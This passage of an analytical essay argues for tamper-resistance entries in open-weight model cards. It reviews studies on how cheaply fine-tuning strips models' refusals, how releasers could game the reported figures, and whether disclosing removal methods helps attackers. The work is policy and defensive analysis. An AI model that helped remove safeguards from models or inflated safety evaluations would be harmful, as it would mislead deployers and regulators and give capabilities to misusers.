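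The letter's signatories concede more about the risks of open weights than some of them do in their own model cards. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the letter acknowledges "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Meta signed the letter but does not acknowledge these risks in its model cards for Llama 4 and Glimmer.

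Neither Xinhua nor Ergocun reports that the letter commits its signatories to publishing documentation, such as model cards, tests of modified models or incident contacts. This is understandable in a letter arguing against restrictions. But the signatories also claim that openness makes AI safer because many outsiders can examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Outsiders can do that work faster if the releaser tells them what it has already tested and where the model failed.

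The text reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) lists evaluation among the benefits for customers, who can "evaluate and adapt models to their own needs". Meta's 2024 guide presented safety work in much the same way.

Ergocun reports that the letter's signatories want the government to invest in shared datasets and evaluation frameworks, which could indirectly improve documentation. A free, well-maintained set of safety tests would save the two contract specialists much of the work of writing their own and make their results comparable with those of larger releasers. It would help with tampering only if it included tests of modified models. The signatories could build and publish such tests without waiting for the government.

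## Measuring and reporting tamper resistance

Shared safety tests would make tamper resistance comparable across models only if releasers also agreed on what to measure. The effort needed to remove a model's safeguards depends on how harmful the modified model has to become and how much general ability it has to keep. Releasers that set these two requirements differently can publish very different figures for equally fragile models.

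### Harm score, budget and breaking cost

Testers can give any version of a model a harm score H between 0 and 1. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, use a score that reflects whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. Let R(b) be the highest harm score that any modification m can reach if its cost C is no more than b and it keeps the model's general ability U at or above a floor u:

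R(b) = the maximum of H(m) over all m with C(m) ≤ b and U(m) ≥ u

R(b) never falls as b rises, because an attacker with more money can still do everything a poorer one can. The breaking cost for a threshold t is the smallest budget at which R(b) reaches that threshold:

B(t) = the smallest b for which R(b) ≥ t

In an invented example, a model has a harm score of 0.05 as released. The best modification for $50 raises it to 0.45, the best for $500 to 0.70, and the best for $5,000 to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the breaking cost is between $50 and $500. With a threshold of 0.8, it is over $5,000, and the threshold may be unreachable on any budget if the model lacks the knowledge to give better answers. A releaser could therefore make the same model look fragile or robust by changing the threshold.

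An attacker may also not need to modify the model at all. Hossain and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.64 for an unmodified Mistral 7B Instruct model, which already exceeds a breaking threshold of 0.6.

The floor on general ability excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer give useful answers. Hossain and colleagues count a modification only if the model loses at most 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition and maximised the harm score alone, one Qwen model's accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%. An automated judge might have rated that model's answers as harmful even if they were of little use to a criminal.

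A floor can also exclude too much. A model that had lost its knowledge of history and law but still gave competent instructions for one type of crime would fail the test, yet remain dangerous. Hossain and colleagues accept that an attack may succeed without preserving general ability, and treat their floor as a practical precaution.

### Why tests give only an upper bound

A tester who reaches the threshold for $500 has shown that the breaking cost is at most $500, but a failed test doesn't give a matching lower bound. Suppose a tester tries 30 modifications costing $500 each and none reaches the threshold. This rules out only those 30, while R($500) is the maximum over every possible modification, including those nobody has thought of. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's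 worst-case behaviour, and that other attacks would probably get more out of their models.

A failed attempt to break a safeguard is still evidence of how much breaking it would cost. If several skilled teams with full access to the weights fail for months, a cost of $500 becomes hard to believe, but it remains quite likely if one inexperienced tester fails in an afternoon. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the releaser reports who tried and with what resources.

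### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference between a model's harm score before and after tampering. In the notation above, the gap at budget b is R(b) − R(0). It measures how much harmful behaviour the safeguards were preventing, whereas the breaking cost is the effort needed to elicit that behaviour.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. It comes from FAR.AI, the non-profit that also tested Inkling. The paper's harm score is the rate at which a model complies with dangerous requests multiplied by the rate at which it correctly answers harmless multiple-choice questions on related science. The researchers avoided testing dangerous knowledge directly because a public set of questions and answers about it could itself be a hazard.

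The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed, so the safety tuning had trained the models to refuse requests without removing their biology knowledge.

The gap grew with model size because larger models answered more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 55% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both complied with 5% of requests before tampering and 95% after it, the smaller model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the larger model's from 0.04 to 0.81. A releaser that tested only the unmodified models would see almost no difference between them.

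The scores are less reliable than the trend. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picks the longest answer would get 46% on the same biology questions, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. The growth with size looks more convincing, because the largest model scores much further above 46%. But the multiplication assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that this may overstate the danger. They also note that two model families are too few to establish a general rule. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, adds that the small datasets used may not fully reveal what a model can do.

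A small gap can mean that a model had few safeguards to lose. This is why the Mistral 7B Instruct model that started at 0.64 rose by only 0.26, to 0.90, after tampering. A releaser could even eliminate the gap by training its model to comply with every request. The gap is therefore informative only when the releaser publishes both scores.

### Defences that outside testers broke

Researchers who design tamper-resistant safety tuning often claim that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues note that outside testers broke even the best defences within several hundred training steps.

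Part of this difference may come from the units. A step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps of ten examples each would use 3,000 examples. Casper and colleagues give the claims in examples and the outcome in steps, while Hossain and colleagues, citing the same work, give both in steps. Neither version is precise enough to show how far a particular claim fell short. The UK AI Security Institute is more pessimistic, writing that a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

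Hossain and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. In smaller tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

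Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with defences against tampering. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. None of the defences reliably withstood the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

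These results are values of R(b) for one search effort. They show that the safeguards broke, but not how little effort was needed to break them, so they cannot be used to rank the models by that effort. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all ended between 0.86 and 0.90, a range too narrow to help a deployer choose between them.

The study also found, more importantly for deployers, that harmless further training raised harm scores, though by much less than malicious training. An undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct model averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. With one of the defences, the average was 0.26 after harmless training and still 0.85 after malicious training. A defence that does not stop an attacker may therefore still protect a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

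### Models that never learned the material

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has produced much more durable safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left one model's data unfiltered. For the others, they removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, which cut 8.4% of the documents from the main training phase. In a shorter second phase, a strong filter removed 9.4% of documents, while a weaker one, which used a second check to restore documents the word list had flagged unnecessarily, removed 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

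The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid those added defences but did not weaken the filtered models' resistance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects in the filtered models.

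This is good evidence that filtering can work. It does not conflict with the poor results for other defences, because Hossain and colleagues tested only models that refuse, not models that lack the knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute also describes filtering as more than ten times as effective, but it took part in the filtering study, so this is not independent confirmation.

The models were not very capable, however. The researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the full set of biology questions, only slightly better than it would have done by always picking the longest answer. They did measure resistance on harder subsets, after removing questions that other models could guess. A stronger model might recover the knowledge more easily, but this study doesn't show whether it would.

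The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, and often found the answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. An additional defence prevented this at first, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds less to the danger in such cases, since a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. This is less reassuring if the model can search thousands of papers faster than a person can.

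### From steps to dollars, hours and skill

Ten thousand steps is a record, but running that many is inexpensive. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more.

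O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle for an attacker may be getting suitable training text. The creators of the biology materials used in the study reported spending over $200,000 on their whole collection of texts and tests, which also covers other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, but they do not know how good the text would have to be. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether obtaining data is a serious obstacle.

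The number of training steps a model withstands is a poor measure of what an attack costs. In an invented example, a releaser announces that its model withstands 5,000 steps of malicious training. Each step takes four seconds on a rented machine that costs $20 an hour, so one run takes 5.6 hours and costs $111. The attacker needs 12 runs to find settings that work, and also has to prepare its own training examples.

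| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 training runs | 67 machine-hours at $20 | $1,333 |
| 2,000 training examples at five minutes each | 167 hours of a specialist's time at $40 | $6,667 |
| Setting up and checking the runs | 30 hours of an experienced engineer's time at $80 | $2,400 |
| Total | 67 machine-hours and 197 working hours | $10,400 |

Attacking a rival model that withstands 10,000 steps costs $11,733, only 13% more than the original attack, because only the cost of the runs doubles. The rival's releaser can nevertheless claim twice the resistance. If suitable examples are already public, the original attack costs $3,733. If the attacker also knows which settings work, the attack needs only one run and perhaps a few hours of an engineer's time.

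The breaking cost is also ambiguous. In this example, a releaser could count only the run that succeeded or include the 11 that failed. The cost of the successful run is closer to what the next attacker will spend once the settings are known, while the total is closer to what the first attacker spent. Both figures are useful if the releaser labels them. Hossain and colleagues address the same problem by reporting the average score across kinds of malicious tampering as well as the worst score, because the average gives some idea of how much an attacker would have to search.

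Prices change, so a dollar figure becomes outdated even if the attack stays the same. A releaser should instead publish the processor-hours, working hours and skill required, so that readers can apply current prices. Skill is the hardest of these to express, but even a vague description such as "an engineer who has fine-tuned models before" is more informative than "5,000 fine-tuning steps".

### Burglary ratings for safes

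Makers of safes have a similar problem, since a burglar with enough time and equipment can open any safe. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), also known as UL 687, divides safes into classes according to the attack they withstand. In the rating TL-30, for example, "TL" stands for "tool" and 30 is the number of minutes the safe must resist attack with tools, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store.

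The classes also specify which part of the safe testers attack and what equipment they use. UL (2009) lists TL-30 among the classes tested on the door and front face, and TL-30X6 among those tested on the door and body, so a buyer can see that a TL-30 rating gives no assurance about the back of the safe. The highest class listed, TXTL-60X6, covers torches and explosives as well as tools.

The threshold is just as definite. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, testers succeed against a TL-15 or TL-30 safe if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Safe and Vault Store says the testers have the manufacturing blueprints and may take a safe apart before the test to see how it works. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute wants audits of open-weight models to include full access to the model.

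A safe's burglary rating counts only the time a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes longer than the rating suggests. Measuring a model's tamper resistance in training steps has the same limitation, because it excludes the time an attacker spends preparing.

Tamper resistance in AI models differs from burglary resistance in safes in three ways. Thirty minutes may be enough for an alarm to bring the police, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has a model's weights at home. A burglar has to open each safe separately, while someone who breaks one copy of a model can give the result to everyone. Finally, a safe's rating is based on testers failing to break in, which is reasonable when burglars' tools change slowly. Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) was reaffirmed in 2020, but a list of known attacks on AI models would not remain adequate for nine years.

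Model cards should therefore use the rating's format without promising the same protection. A releaser can specify the threshold, the kinds of attack and the attacker's resources, but should treat a failed attack as an observation made on a specific date.

### A five-line entry for a model card

An entry for an invented model might read as follows.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Harm score of 0.6 with at most a 10% loss of general ability. Score as released: 0.04. |
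| Tampering tested | Malicious further training and ordinary fine-tuning on business documents. Not tested: direct changes to the weights, or a modified model with web search. |
| Budget | Up to 400 processor-hours and 200 working hours by two engineers experienced in fine-tuning. |
| Result | Malicious training reached the threshold with 30 processor-hours and 25 working hours, including failed attempts. Highest score within the budget: 0.82. Highest score after ordinary fine-tuning: 0.21. |
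| Tester | An outside laboratory paid by the releaser, with full access to the weights. Tests completed in June 2026. |

The breaking cost is at most $2,090, at $3 per processor-hour and $80 per working hour. The safety gap is 0.78, the difference between the scores of 0.82 and 0.04. Ordinary training raised the harm score from 0.04 to as much as 0.21, so a deployer that plans to fine-tune the model should test the refusals again.

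If the attacks fail, the result line should read "threshold not reached within this budget", followed by the highest score. The releaser should not shorten this to "tamper-resistant", because failing to find a successful attack within the budget does not show that the model has that property.

The entry would add detail to the "effort required" field in Chae and colleagues' safety card, but would not replace a worst-case estimate such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

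### Whether the entry would mislead

One objection is that the entry covers too few attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mainly tested fine-tuning, although several other kinds of modification are known to weaken safeguards. They also note that no testing framework covers them all. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models and found that one kind of tampering produced the highest harm score in 14 of them. A releaser that tested only that kind would have missed the highest score for the other seven.

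A successful attack sets a valid upper bound on tamper resistance, however many other attacks the tester left out. If every attack fails, though, an untested attack could overturn the conclusion. Current safeguards nearly always break, so testing a narrow range of attacks does limited damage to an entry today. Coverage will matter more if filtering or another defence starts to hold, and the list of untested attacks will then be the most important part of the entry.

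Releasers might also design their models to do well on the figure. Hossain and colleagues show how this could happen. They adjusted one defence to resist a weakened form of an attack, and it reduced a Qwen model's harm score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of the defences they tested in this way scored at least 0.82. A releaser that reported only the weaker test could truthfully claim a large improvement.

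A releaser can also raise its published breaking cost by testing badly. The figure is the cost of the cheapest attack the testers found, so a releaser that hires better testers will usually have to publish a lower number. If customers prefer the higher number, they will reward the less careful releaser. The budget and tester lines help an attentive reader notice weak testing, but they don't remove the incentive.

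The better remedy is for an outside body to set a common threshold and budget and to choose the attacks without telling releasers in advance. It should also publish each model's general ability before tampering, because the floor an attacker has to meet is relative to the released model, and a defence that badly damages the model also lowers that floor.

The hardest objection to answer is that these figures can give false reassurance. "Withstood 10,000 steps" sounds like strong protection to someone who does not know that the steps cost about $100. Even "30 processor-hours and 25 working hours" may reassure a reader who forgets that later attackers can download the finished derivative model. The figure describes the resources the first attacker needed at the date of the test, and the entry itself should include that qualification.

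Still, publishing no figure can also cause false reassurance. A deployer who reads that a model "underwent extensive safety tuning" has no way to know that an engineer could undo it in less than a week. A figure of $2,090 would correct that impression, and most honest entries for current models would probably be similarly unflattering. The risk of false reassurance is greater when the figure is high or the attack failed, so a releaser with an impressive result should have to provide more evidence, including a repeat of the test by a team that did not help develop the defence.

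## Whether disclosure helps attackers

Anyone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can read the same model card as a deployer, including any figures on how easily testers removed them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that describing malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss could inform adversaries. They judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed this risk because they shared only high-level details. They did not release the modified models.

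The researchers give this judgement in a short paragraph and don't estimate how much disclosure helps attackers or benefits others, but it seems right for gpt-oss. They point out that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models, and that disabling refusals had long been studied. The researchers' method of training the model in biology and hacking was less familiar, but an outline of it is useful mainly to people with expertise and computing power, who could have worked out much of it themselves. The researchers also report that several approaches added little, which might spare an attacker some failed experiments.

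Because OpenAI withheld the modified models, outsiders cannot rerun the tests on them and have to rely on OpenAI's scores. But publishing the models would have made them available to people who could never have produced them on their own.

### Five levels of disclosure

A releaser can disclose what it knows about tampering at five levels of detail.

| What the releaser discloses | What an attacker gains | What a deployer gains |
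|---|---|---|
| Users can remove the safeguards | Almost nothing | A reason to test derivative models, and to retest after fine-tuning |
| The cost of removing them | Some help in deciding whether to try, and on which model | An idea of how fragile the safeguards are |
| What the modified model can do | An idea of which model is worth modifying | Little for its own product |
| The method | Fewer failed attempts and less need for skill | Almost nothing, unless it builds or tests defences |
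| The modified model itself | A finished tool that needs little skill | Almost nothing |

The capability level is more useful to policymakers than the table suggests, since they must decide whether such releases need rules. The method is useful to people who design defences or want to check a result. A releaser can share the method with them privately, as NIST's guidelines allow, without publishing instructions.

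On this scale, OpenAI disclosed the capability level and outlined the method, but said little about the cost. Fear of helping attackers hardly explains this omission, because an attacker probably learns at least as much from the capability scores OpenAI published.

### The argument that documentation is a roadmap

The argument against detailed documentation is that it shows attackers how to attack a model. This holds only if attackers read the documentation, don't already know what is in it, and can attack more easily because of it, and if the resulting harm exceeds the benefit to everyone else.

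Some attackers read technical reports, but many probably don't. One would-be scammer who asked a cybercrime forum how to get around a model's guardrails was referred to a tool rather than to technical reports. However, disclosure may help many attackers even if only one capable person reads it, because that person can share a modified model with the rest.

It is harder to tell whether attackers already have the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "counterfactual possession". Publication changes little if an attacker would discover the same thing independently or hear it from another attacker. They conclude that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

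Who benefits from a disclosure depends on the kind of knowledge disclosed. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a scientific insight mainly helps highly capable people who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less capable people, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Publishing a modified model therefore helps many more people than publishing an outline of how someone made it.

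The effect on an attacker's costs also depends on how detailed the disclosure is. In the earlier example of a $10,400 attack, knowing the right settings cut the number of training runs from 12 to one. Someone who knows only the price still has to do all 12, although they know that the attack can succeed.

The last assumption, that disclosure does more harm than good, is plausible for publishing the removal method or the modified model, since deployers gain almost nothing from either. It is weak for a plain statement that users can remove the safeguards. For details about the cost of removal and the modified model's capabilities, its plausibility depends on how new the information is and whether anyone can use it to reduce the harm.

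### Evidence from software flaws

Computer security specialists have a similar dispute about vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Supporters of "full disclosure" want to publish a vulnerability even before a fix is available, arguing that public pressure makes the software's maker fix it faster. Opponents reply that this leaves users exposed until the fix is released.

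Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied attacks that began before a vulnerability became public. They used records of which program files people had downloaded, and when, from 11 million Windows computers whose owners ran Symantec security software and had agreed to share data. They searched these records for malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities, and checked whether any had appeared before the vulnerability was disclosed.

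The study found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were exploited that early. Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew to between 2 and 100,000 times what it had been.

Part of the increase comes from counting different things before and after disclosure. The earlier figures count downloads of the malicious files, while the later ones count detections by antivirus software, which can usually recognise an attack only once the vulnerability is known. The study also had no comparison group of similar vulnerabilities that stayed secret, and some attacks might have spread without disclosure. These problems could easily account for a doubling, but much less easily for a 100,000-fold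 increase.

Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Disclosure probably brought in many attackers who had not known about the vulnerabilities. But before that, a few attackers had known about them for most of a year while their targets had not, so secrecy had also protected attackers.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on vulnerabilities that were still secret, public without a patch, or public with one. They used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to recognise. They counted attacks on 328 vulnerabilities during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

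In a simple comparison with vulnerabilities that stayed secret, publication raised attacks by 0.74 per computer per day. This figure appears to be wrong, because the table behind it lists a fall from 2.24 attacks a day to 0.28 as a rise. Recalculating from the table's daily averages gives about 0.27. The researchers' preferred method, which allows for lasting differences between vulnerabilities, gives about 0.11. All three estimates are increases, but only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities were attacked during the study, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

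Arora and colleagues also found that attackers learn from patches. An attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The first attack came after 16 days on average when a vulnerability had a patch, and after 40 days when it did not. For vulnerabilities that were already public, some of their estimates show that a patch increases the number of attacks and others show a decrease, depending on the method.

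*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure than after more limited disclosure. A Temple University course summary of the study adds that the total number of attacks did not change, because attackers were more active early on but the vulnerability stopped being useful sooner. For software, full disclosure may therefore mainly affect when attacks happen.

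Publishing a working attack method before a fix exists is the hardest kind of disclosure to justify. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 exploited vulnerabilities. They found that attackers gained a head start when someone published attack code before a patch was available, and that the publication did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent.

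### Why AI research may differ

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions because it feared misuse, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, for example, built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. One of them objected to OpenAI's delay of several months, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month.

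Shevlane and Dafoe argue that these comparisons assume too much. Disclosing a software vulnerability often helps defenders because a patch is usually easy to write, removes the problem completely and can reach users automatically. If one of these conditions fails, disclosure helps defenders less. Their example is a researcher who published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

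AI misuse often exploits habits that are hard to replace. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, a weakness nobody can patch. A system that detected artificial speech might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

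They deliberately limit their conclusion to security, leaving out other benefits of publication such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of AI companies, and they offer a framework rather than measurements. Their conclusion also applies less directly to model cards than to new research. By the time someone reads the card for an open-weight model, the releaser has usually published the weights, which are far more useful to an attacker than anything in the card. A releaser worried about helping attackers should therefore apply the framework to the weights first.

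Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. OpenAI's choice to publish capability scores but withhold its modified models does well on this test. If every releaser did the same, policymakers could compare releases, and attackers would gain fairly little. Attackers would gain more if every releaser published a full method, because they could combine the best parts of each.

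### The attacker keeps the flawed copy

The potential victim of a software vulnerability runs the flawed program and has good reason to install a patch, whereas an attacker who removes a model's safeguards runs the model and has no reason to replace it. Even a releaser that invents a perfect defence can put it only into its next model. Disclosing that a safeguard can be removed therefore has to be useful in some other way, by improving deployers' defences, the next release or policy.

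Deployers benefit least directly from disclosure, because testing their own products does not protect other people from someone else's copy of the model. The exception is when attackers can exploit a weakness in the deployer's own product. For example, Meta's card for Muse Glimmer reports how often hidden instructions hijacked the model. As with software vulnerabilities, the deployer is the potential victim of such attacks, and can add a filter, restrict the model's tools or switch to a better model. Releasers have a stronger reason to disclose these weaknesses promptly, although a fix still reaches only the deployers who hear of it and act.

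Disclosure helps more with future releases. Other developers could learn from OpenAI's study that the company's filtering of biology data had not made the modified gpt-oss-120b noticeably weaker in biology, which gave them a reason to filter differently. This helps only if they read the study before they train their models. It doesn't make gpt-oss-120b any safer, and attackers can use the finding immediately.

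Announcing an improved safeguard, like releasing a software patch, can also reveal a weakness in the earlier version. Suppose a releaser announces that version 2 of its model resists a kind of tampering that defeated version 1. This lets deployers know they should upgrade, but it also shows attackers what works on version 1, which remains available. The releaser could give deployers the information they need by describing the improvement in general terms.

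Disclosure works most slowly through policy, but policy can help third parties, who can seldom protect themselves. If a government knows that an engineer can remove a model's refusals in a few days, it will give those refusals little weight when it assesses a release. It may instead consider what the modified model can do, or fund defences outside the model. It can do all of this without the removal method being public.

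### When removal is common knowledge

Disclosure is easiest to justify for ordinary refusals. Thousands of derivative models without refusals are already public, so an attacker learns nothing from reading in a model card that users can remove them. Shevlane and Dafoe note that warning about misuse is redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, and this warning probably is redundant for security specialists. But a small firm choosing its first model may not know that refusals can be removed, and it would stay uninformed if the releaser left the warning out.

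Someone who favours secrecy can reply that figures reveal more than a warning does, since a table comparing the dangerous capabilities of ten models and the cost of removing their safeguards would help an attacker choose among them. The cost figures would make little difference, because an attacker can usually download a derivative whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Capability scores are more sensitive. Attackers can already rank models roughly by the general abilities that developers advertise, but a test of a specific dangerous skill can add to that ranking. For example, a reader could not have confidently inferred from general scores that gpt-oss-120b led on unpublished laboratory procedures.

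Publishing scores does help attackers, though probably only a little. An overall score doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. Without scores, as with Inkling, nobody outside the company can check a claim that a release adds little risk. A reasonable compromise is to publish overall scores and withhold the test questions, the model's answers and any breakdown that shows which steps of an attack the model handles best.

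### A newly found weakness

Secrecy is much easier to justify when the weakness is new. Suppose a model resists every known kind of tampering because its training data was filtered, and a researcher then finds a cheap way to restore the missing knowledge. No modified model exists yet. Five other people could find the weakness themselves, and another 45 could exploit it if someone published the method. Each person able to exploit it has an independent 2% chance of sharing a modified model publicly.

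If the method stays secret, the chance that at least one of the five shares a modified model is about 10%. If the researcher publishes the method, 50 people can exploit it and the chance rises to about 64%. Once such a model is public, people with no skill can use it too. Publishing a method can therefore have an effect fairly close to that of publishing the modified model.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that secrecy may fail anyway. Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers had exploited software vulnerabilities for months before the public knew about them, and someone may already be using an undisclosed method to remove a model's safeguards. A researcher who finds a software vulnerability can set the maker a deadline and publish once a patch is ready. But no patch will reach the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so waiting for one would mean keeping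 the method secret indefinitely.

A researcher who defeats a safeguard can separate the finding from the method, sharing the method privately with the releaser, developers who plan to use the same defence, and a government institute that can confirm the result. The releaser should then correct its model card, because deployers and policymakers may be relying on its claim that the safeguard resists attack, which is now known to be false. The correction could state that testers have defeated the safeguard, roughly what resources this took, and what the modified model can do.

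Even this tells attackers that the defence can be broken, and some will start looking for a way. For a weakness that could help someone build a biological weapon, delaying disclosure by a few weeks seems justified if other developers are about to release models with the same defence, since they can still change their plans. A longer delay is harder to justify, because each new release that relies on the broken defence adds another model that nobody can withdraw.

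## Whether warnings change what people do

Disclosure reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. A deployer who reads that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals might retest them, or might accept the warning and carry on as before. Researchers have hardly studied how deployers respond, but they have studied warnings on household products and medicines for decades, and that work gives some idea of what to expect from warnings in a model card.

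### From noticing to acting

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning changes behaviour only if the person notices it, understands it, believes it, and cares enough about the danger to go to the trouble of taking the precaution. A warning can fail at any of these stages, so clearer wording doesn't help someone who never sees the label. In *Preface to the Special Issue*, Mayhorn and Wogalter add that a warning's surroundings also matter, including the other text on the label and the people present.

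A US survey about asbestos-lined hair dryers gives an idea of how many people stop at each step between hearing a warning and acting on it. Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a review for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, summarises the 1980 results. Among hair dryer owners, 85% knew of the concern about asbestos, but only 44% of those who knew had checked their own dryer, or about 37 of every 100 owners. About a fifth of those who checked found asbestos, and 27 of those who found it (85%) stopped using the dryer. Of those 27, five took up the remedy offered in the recall, nine threw the dryer away, and 13 kept it without using it.

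In the survey, most people who failed to act knew about the danger but did not check their dryer for asbestos. Few who found asbestos ignored it. The recall looks like a failure if researchers count how many people took up the remedy, but much better if they count how many stopped using the dryer.

### What product labels achieve

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated the effect of product warnings. Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior*, covered 15 studies and found that warnings generally led to safer behaviour, although much of the variation between studies was unexplained. Argo and Main (2004) collected 72 effect sizes from 39 papers and separated five outcomes, from attention to behaviour. Purmehdi (2016) conducted the largest meta-analysis, in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives*, using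 243 effect sizes from 66 papers and 33,243 participants. Purmehdi and three colleagues later published it as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017).

Purmehdi distinguishes labels that explain how to use a product safely, such as "wear gloves", from labels that urge people to use less of it or stop, such as those on cigarette packs. The figures below are correlations, where 0 means no association with the warning and 1 means a perfect association.

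| Outcome | Safe-use labels | Labels urging less use or none |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgement | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

If half of a group saw a warning and half of the whole group behaved safely, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 70% of those who saw the warning behaved safely, compared with about 30% of those who didn't. With a correlation of 0.18, the shares would be 59% and 41%.

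Those shares are probably too favourable, because Purmehdi counted some intentions as behaviour, such as the intention to quit smoking, and even people's opinions about whether a label would encourage others to quit. Results also varied widely. For behaviour, the plausible results for a single study range from −0.30 to 0.88, so a particular warning might do nothing or even backfire. However, three tests found no sign of publication bias, and field experiments produced about the same average effect (0.31) as laboratory experiments with a control group (0.32).

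Safe-use labels had a larger effect on behaviour than on judgement, which is odd, since people are supposed to form a judgement before they act. The two averages come largely from different studies, which may explain the difference. People may also follow a simple instruction without thinking much about the danger. If so, a model card can change what deployers do without alarming them.

Purmehdi suggests several reasons why labels urging people to stop using a product work less well. The harm from smoking is distant and uncertain, whereas a chemical burns the eyes at once. People who wear goggles can also keep using the chemical, while smokers can follow a cigarette warning only by quitting, which makes some of them defensive.

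Wogalter and colleagues say a warning should specifically name the hazard, the consequence and the precaution. For example, "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured", and the label should state which protective equipment to wear. Studies link explicit warnings to a better understanding of the hazard and more use of protective equipment.

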